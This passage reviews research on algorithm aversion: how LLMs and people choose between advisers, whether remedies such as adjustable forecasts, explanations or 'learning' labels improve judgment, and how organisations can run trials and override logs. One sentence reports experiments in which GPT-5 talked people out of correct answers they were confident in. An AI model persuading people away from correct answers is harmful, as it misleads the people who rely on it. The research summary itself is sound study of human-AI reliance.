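Agents that choose between two advisers can abandon the better one early and never return to it. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 send each of 50 arithmetic questions to one of two simulated peers, which were right 60% and 50% of the time. Before each choice, the model saw both peers' records and a reminder that a peer with few attempts might deserve more testing. The models often committed to one peer within a few rounds and gave it nearly every question, even when it was the worse one. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the others in several versions of the test.

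In a version where the peers had success rates of 60% and 40%, Qwen2.5-7B mostly used the worse peer in the last ten rounds in half of its runs. Picking a peer at random at the start and never switching would have done as well. Choi and colleagues then gave the model a formula that adds a bonus for peers with few trials, much like Haupt and Narayanan's correction for the hot stove effect. This cut the share of runs that ended with the worse peer to 23%. When a calculator worked out the scores for the model, the share fell to zero.

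*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1 almost always began with the same one of two equally good options, and that early wins then reinforced the choice. A model may therefore settle too soon on one adviser and neglect a good one that it has hardly tried and never seen fail.

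## What keeps people engaged, and whether it improves their judgment

Language models chose better between two advisers when a program kept score for them. Most remedies for people are designed to make an algorithm easier to accept. People may then follow its advice more often (adherence) or get better at telling its good advice from its bad (discrimination), but only better discrimination helps when the algorithm fits poorly.

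Suppose a question has two possible answers, an algorithm picks the right one 75% of the time, and people's errors are independent of the algorithm's. Someone who is right 60% of the time disagrees with the algorithm in 45% of cases, and the algorithm is right in two thirds of those. If a remedy for algorithm aversion gets her to defer to the algorithm in a third of all disagreements, regardless of who is right, her accuracy rises from 60% to 65%. A colleague who is right 90% of the time is right in three quarters of her disagreements with the algorithm, so the same remedy lowers her accuracy from 90% to 85%. If both learned to defer in half of the cases where the algorithm was right and they were wrong, and in no others, their accuracy would rise to 75% and about 94%.

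### More adherence without better discrimination

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each participant judged 16 listings with advice from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model. Three car experts decided the correct answers, and the researchers chose listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time.

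Participants overrode the advice on 30.5% of trials, rejecting correct advice on 20.8% and wrong advice on 9.7%. They therefore made the right decision on 75 − 20.8 + 9.7 = 63.9% of trials, compared with 75% if they had always followed the advice. Overriding equally often but at random would have given about 60%, so participants had some skill at choosing what to reject. But with two possible answers, overriding improves accuracy only if more than half of the rejected advice is wrong, and only about a third of the advice they rejected was wrong.

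The researchers tested two ways of showing people more of the AI's reasoning. Some participants saw GPT-5.1's overall advice along with what it had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. Some received written explanations. The table shows how often each group followed correct and wrong advice, and the difference between the two rates, which is a simple measure of how well people told correct advice from wrong.

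| What participants saw | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall advice only** | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 points | 61.8% |
| **Separate conclusions as well** | 72.1% | 63.8% | 8.3 points | 63.1% |
| **Explanation as well** | 71.8% | 60.0% | 11.8 points | 63.9% |
| **Both** | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 points | 66.9% |

With both additions, people made the right decision five percentage points more often, mainly because they followed more of the AI's advice, both good and bad, and most of it was correct. Their ability to tell good advice from bad hardly changed. If the AI had been right on only 30% of listings and people had followed good and bad advice at these same rates, the two additions would have lowered their accuracy from 51% to 48%.

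Showing people the separate conclusions changed what they did only when the conclusions agreed. On those listings, it raised the rate at which people followed wrong advice from 62.5% to 75%. The researchers had arranged for the advice to be right equally often whether or not the conclusions agreed, so agreement was not evidence that the advice was right. Participants had some reason to trust it, because agreement between two independent sources is usually good evidence. But both conclusions came from the same model, which can make the same mistake twice, and participants never learned the right answers, so they couldn't discover that agreement didn't make the advice more reliable.

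Mishra and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which people got better at telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones when they received information about reliability, such as the chance that a particular recommendation was correct. Warnings about unusual cases help in a similar way, by indicating when an algorithm is likely to be wrong.

### Letting people adjust the forecast

The best-known remedy for algorithm aversion is to let people adjust an algorithm's forecasts slightly. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports a study in which people predicted how real high-school students had scored on a maths test. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged if they chose it, while others could adjust them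 within limits.

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test with predictions of hourly bicycle rentals. The table shows how many people chose the model in each experiment.

| Experiment | No changes allowed | Limited changes allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Test scores, in a laboratory** | 32% | 73% to 76% |
| **Test scores, online** | 47% | 68% to 71% |
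| **Bicycle rentals, online** | 51% | 74% |

The size of the permitted adjustment had little effect on whether people chose the model. In the online experiment with test scores, 71% chose it when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 68% did when they could move it by only 2. Letting people adjust another person's forecasts also made them more willing to use those forecasts, by about as much as it did with the model's. Allowing adjustments therefore seems to address a general reluctance to give up control rather than a particular dislike of algorithms.

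Being able to adjust the forecasts made people more accurate mainly because it kept them close to the model, which forecast better than they did on their own. The adjustments themselves added no detectable accuracy. In a third experiment, 818 people made ten forecasts by a method the researchers assigned, learned their average error and then chose a method for ten more. In the second round, those who used the model unchanged were off by 18.2 percentiles on average, and those who adjusted it by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9, a difference that could easily be chance. People who adjusted it freely were off by 20.3, and those who relied on themselves by 24.5.

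A limit on adjustments can do harm when people have information the algorithm lacks. The shop manager in the earlier example ordered 120 notebooks in both weeks. That was 20 too many in the first week, when she was merely optimistic, and 20 too few in the second, when a school was buying extra. If she could change the algorithm's forecast of 100 by no more than 10, she would order 110 both times, which is 10 too many in the first week and 30 too few in the second. Her errors total 40 notebooks with or without the limit. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that tight limits may not help forecasters who have important information of their own.

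### Showing how the model works

Bohlen and colleagues also tested whether people would use a model more if they could see how it worked. Their model added up the separate effects of six factors, including temperature and time of day, and half of the 280 participants saw a graph of each effect. Among those who had to choose whether to use the model, 63.9% chose it with the graphs and 60.2% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Average errors were 109 bicycles with the graphs and 116 without, and this difference could also be due to chance.

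The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. The researchers estimated that they would have needed about 1,300 participants to reliably detect such a small effect on errors. Participants also saw the graphs before they knew they would have to choose, so they had little reason to study them. But knowing how a model works in general may not help people spot its mistakes. Mishra and colleagues cite work by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who found that showing people how a model reached its prediction could make them less likely to notice large errors.

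In the bicycle study, 68 participants predicted more accurately than the model, and 67 of them could see its predictions. Bohlen and colleagues suggest that seeing the predictions lets people find and correct the model's mistakes. However, only about four in ten of the 165 participants who could see and change the predictions beat the model. Someone who tossed a coin to decide whether to nudge each prediction slightly up or down would beat the model about half the time. People who could make any change they liked were off by 100 bicycles on average, compared with about 80 for the model, so their changes made the predictions less accurate overall.

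### Evidence that an algorithm learns

Some people distrust algorithms because they expect them to repeat their mistakes. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, gave 200 people the record of either a psychologist or an algorithm that assessed personality traits. Both were right 80% of the time. People trusted the psychologist slightly more, by 4.99 to 4.62 on a seven-point scale, and thought the psychologist was much better able to learn from mistakes, by 5.77 to 4.48.

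In a further study with 400 people, some participants saw that the record had improved, from 60% correct in the first three months to 70% in the first six months and 80% in the first year. Seeing this improvement raised trust in the algorithm from 4.48 to 5.00, about the same as trust in the psychologist. Evidence of improvement made no difference to how much people trusted the psychologist.

The extra trust may well have been reasonable. If the figures are running totals and the number of assessments was steady, the algorithm was right 90% of the time in the second half of the year. But participants may have read each figure as the algorithm's accuracy at that date. On that reading, it had only just reached 80%, so its record was worse than a steady 80%, though it might still have been improving. A record like this can help someone decide whether to return to an algorithm she once rejected,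 but she can't use it to tell which of the algorithm's assessments are wrong.

A label can have a similar effect to a record of improvement. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (Chacon, Kausel and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 1,167 participants, who could earn money in financial or healthcare tasks. Participants used an algorithm more when it carried a "learning" label. A label is easier to provide than a record but also easier to abuse, because a supplier could attach it to an algorithm that learns slowly or from unsuitable cases. A buyer should ask for accuracy figures from successive periods, preferably on cases like her own.

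### Seeing the advice before choosing

People can also become more willing to use an AI after reading its advice. In the main experiment of *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, 642 people considered dilemmas from "The Ethicist", a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Among those who saw only the dilemmas, 72.6% preferred advice from a human expert to advice from an AI. A second group read answers by Appiah and by GPT-4, a 2023 model, and was told the source of each. In this group, 53.2% preferred Appiah's answer, compared with 46.3% in a third group that read the answers without being told the sources.

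The fall from 72.6% to 53.2% is hard to interpret because the question changed as well. The first group said whose advice they would want in the letter-writer's place, while the others said which answer was more useful to the writer. Someone might find the AI's answer more useful and still want to hear from a human. Comparing the second and third groups gives a cleaner result, which suggests that knowing the source lowered preference for the AI's answer by about seven percentage points.

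These dilemmas have no agreed answers, so the experiment can't show whether reading the advice made people better at telling good advice from bad. Readers may have judged the writing more than the advice. Knowledge at Wharton reports that Appiah attributed the AI's success partly to its persuasiveness. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, GPT-5 talked many people out of correct answers they had been about 90% sure of, so an impressive answer is weak evidence that an AI is right.

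When answers can be scored, a record of past errors is a better guide. Once the students in Osaka knew their own average error, they gave much less weight to the bad algorithm. They had become better at telling a good algorithm from a bad one. Someone deciding whether to abandon an algorithm needs that skill, even if she can't tell which of its forecasts are wrong.

### Workload and speed

How busy people are also affects whether they follow an algorithm. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Algorithm Reliance*, Snyder, Keppler and Leider had participants make recommendations to customers, who arrived faster for some participants than for others. Some participants had advice from a superior algorithm, some from an inferior one, and some had none. People were more willing to use the advice when the algorithm was better and when they were busier.

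People took some account of the algorithm's quality, but not enough. Those with the superior algorithm made better recommendations than people without one, while those with the inferior algorithm made slightly worse ones. A heavier workload doesn't make the algorithm's advice more accurate, but following it more when busy can still be sensible if customers would rather have a quick answer than a slightly better one.

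Participants with an algorithm worked faster than those without one only when they were busy and had the superior algorithm, although everyone would have benefited from working faster. An organisation that tried a good algorithm in a quiet month and measured only speed could wrongly conclude that it was useless. A short trial could also mislead, because busy participants with the superior algorithm worked especially fast in later periods, when they increasingly defaulted to its advice.

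In the University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*, Snyder says firms can't expect efficiency until workers have had time to learn that an algorithm performs well. Her colleague Samantha Keppler adds that managers should decide whether they want an algorithm to make people faster or more accurate. They need to decide this before a trial, since the same algorithm could pass on one measure and fail on the other.

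### When good advice is hard to use

Sometimes an algorithm advises on a whole strategy, and people have to work out how to apply it. In *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making*, Lee and Sinchaisri studied a game in which players ran a virtual kitchen and assigned its workers chopping, cooking and plating. After the chef left, an algorithm that had analysed earlier games advised players to have the server cook two of the four burgers. This seemed odd, because the server was slow at cooking.

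In an earlier experiment by Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri with 1,011 players, only 24% to 48% of players given the algorithm's tip followed it. Other players were given a tip from people who had already played, which was to have the server cook once, and 83% to 88% followed it. Yet 19% of those who received the algorithm's tip found the fastest solution in the last round, compared with under 1% of everyone else.

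Some players gave up on the algorithm's tip after a single attempt, but a player can't tell from one slow round whether the tip is bad or he has used it badly. One player followed the tip in the first round after the chef left, took 41 steps, and decided "I don't think it was a good tip". He then took 38 steps in each of the other three rounds. Another player ignored the tip for two rounds, taking 38 steps each time. He then tried it and finished in 36 steps, and in the next round in 34, the fewest possible.

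Abandoning the tip was not necessarily a big mistake. Players could finish in 35 steps with the server cooking once, so the tip saved only one step per round for someone who could find the best plan without it. Most players were more than one step from the best plan, but they had only four rounds to experiment.

Lee and Sinchaisri then asked 60 new players what had kept them from using the tip. Players were less likely to intend to follow it in later rounds if they said it felt counterintuitive, was hard to apply or had led to bad results. They gave these reasons after playing, so some may have been justifying a choice they had already made. More than half also worried that trying the tip would reduce their pay in the early rounds. An employer could remove that worry by paying staff a flat rate while they learn to use a new algorithm.

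### Postponing the verdict

Organisations can set a fixed trial period so that people don't judge an algorithm on its first few results. Staff use the algorithm, or record its advice in a shadow trial, for a preset number of cases. A bad start then can't end the trial early, which avoids the hot stove effect.

The third experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues was a short online version of such a trial. Participants had to use the model for ten forecasts before they could choose whether to keep using it. More than 80% of every group kept using it in some way, even after learning how large their errors were. In the second round, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts chose to use them unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not. A trial may therefore win more acceptance if people have some control.

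Everyone in the experiment went through the trial, so we can't tell from it how many would have used the model without a trial. The experiment also didn't test whether the model suited them. Participants who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged made none of their own in the first round, so they had nothing to compare the model's forecasts with.

An override log is more likely to improve discrimination. Each time someone overrides the algorithm, she records both answers and her reason, and adds the outcome once she knows it. Suppose a manager's log contains 100 overrides and her forecast was closer than the algorithm's in 49 of them. Her overrides seem to make little difference. The reasons show more:

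| Reason for the override | Overrides | Manager was closer |
|---|---|---|
| **News from a customer** | 40 | 28 (70%) |
| **The forecast looked wrong** | 60 | 21 (35%) |

Neither result is likely to be luck. She should keep overriding forecasts when she has news from a customer, but stop overriding them when they merely look wrong. If some errors cost much more than others, she should also record how large each error is.

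Requiring a reason could also discourage overrides in general, including good ones, because following the algorithm would take less effort. An organisation could reduce this effect by also asking for a reason in a random sample of cases where staff follow the algorithm. Fildes and Goodwin looked at whether companies keep such logs, but did not compare forecasters who kept good logs with those who kept none, so their work doesn't show how much a log improves judgment.

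A review rule sets out in advance when the organisation will judge the algorithm and what result would make it stop using the algorithm. In the running example, the decision maker could agree to record 30 cases and return to the algorithm if its advice was wrong eight times or fewer. The rule should also cover what would justify stopping early, such as a serious injury, and what would require a new test, such as a new version. In Illinois, a rule could have required the model to flag a set share of the children who later came to serious harm. Beverly Walker could then have judged it on more than a few terrible cases.

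Support for review rules comes mainly from mathematics. Wald worked out when to stop a test, and *The Challenger* analysed how to space reviews of a model that is still learning, but neither tested whether managers keep to a rule after an algorithm makes an embarrassing mistake. In the experiments with language models, a stopping rule worked less well when it was written in the prompt than when a program enforced it. People may not behave the same way, but an organisation could guard against managers ignoring the rule by having someone who neither bought the algorithm nor works with it decide whether it has met the rule.
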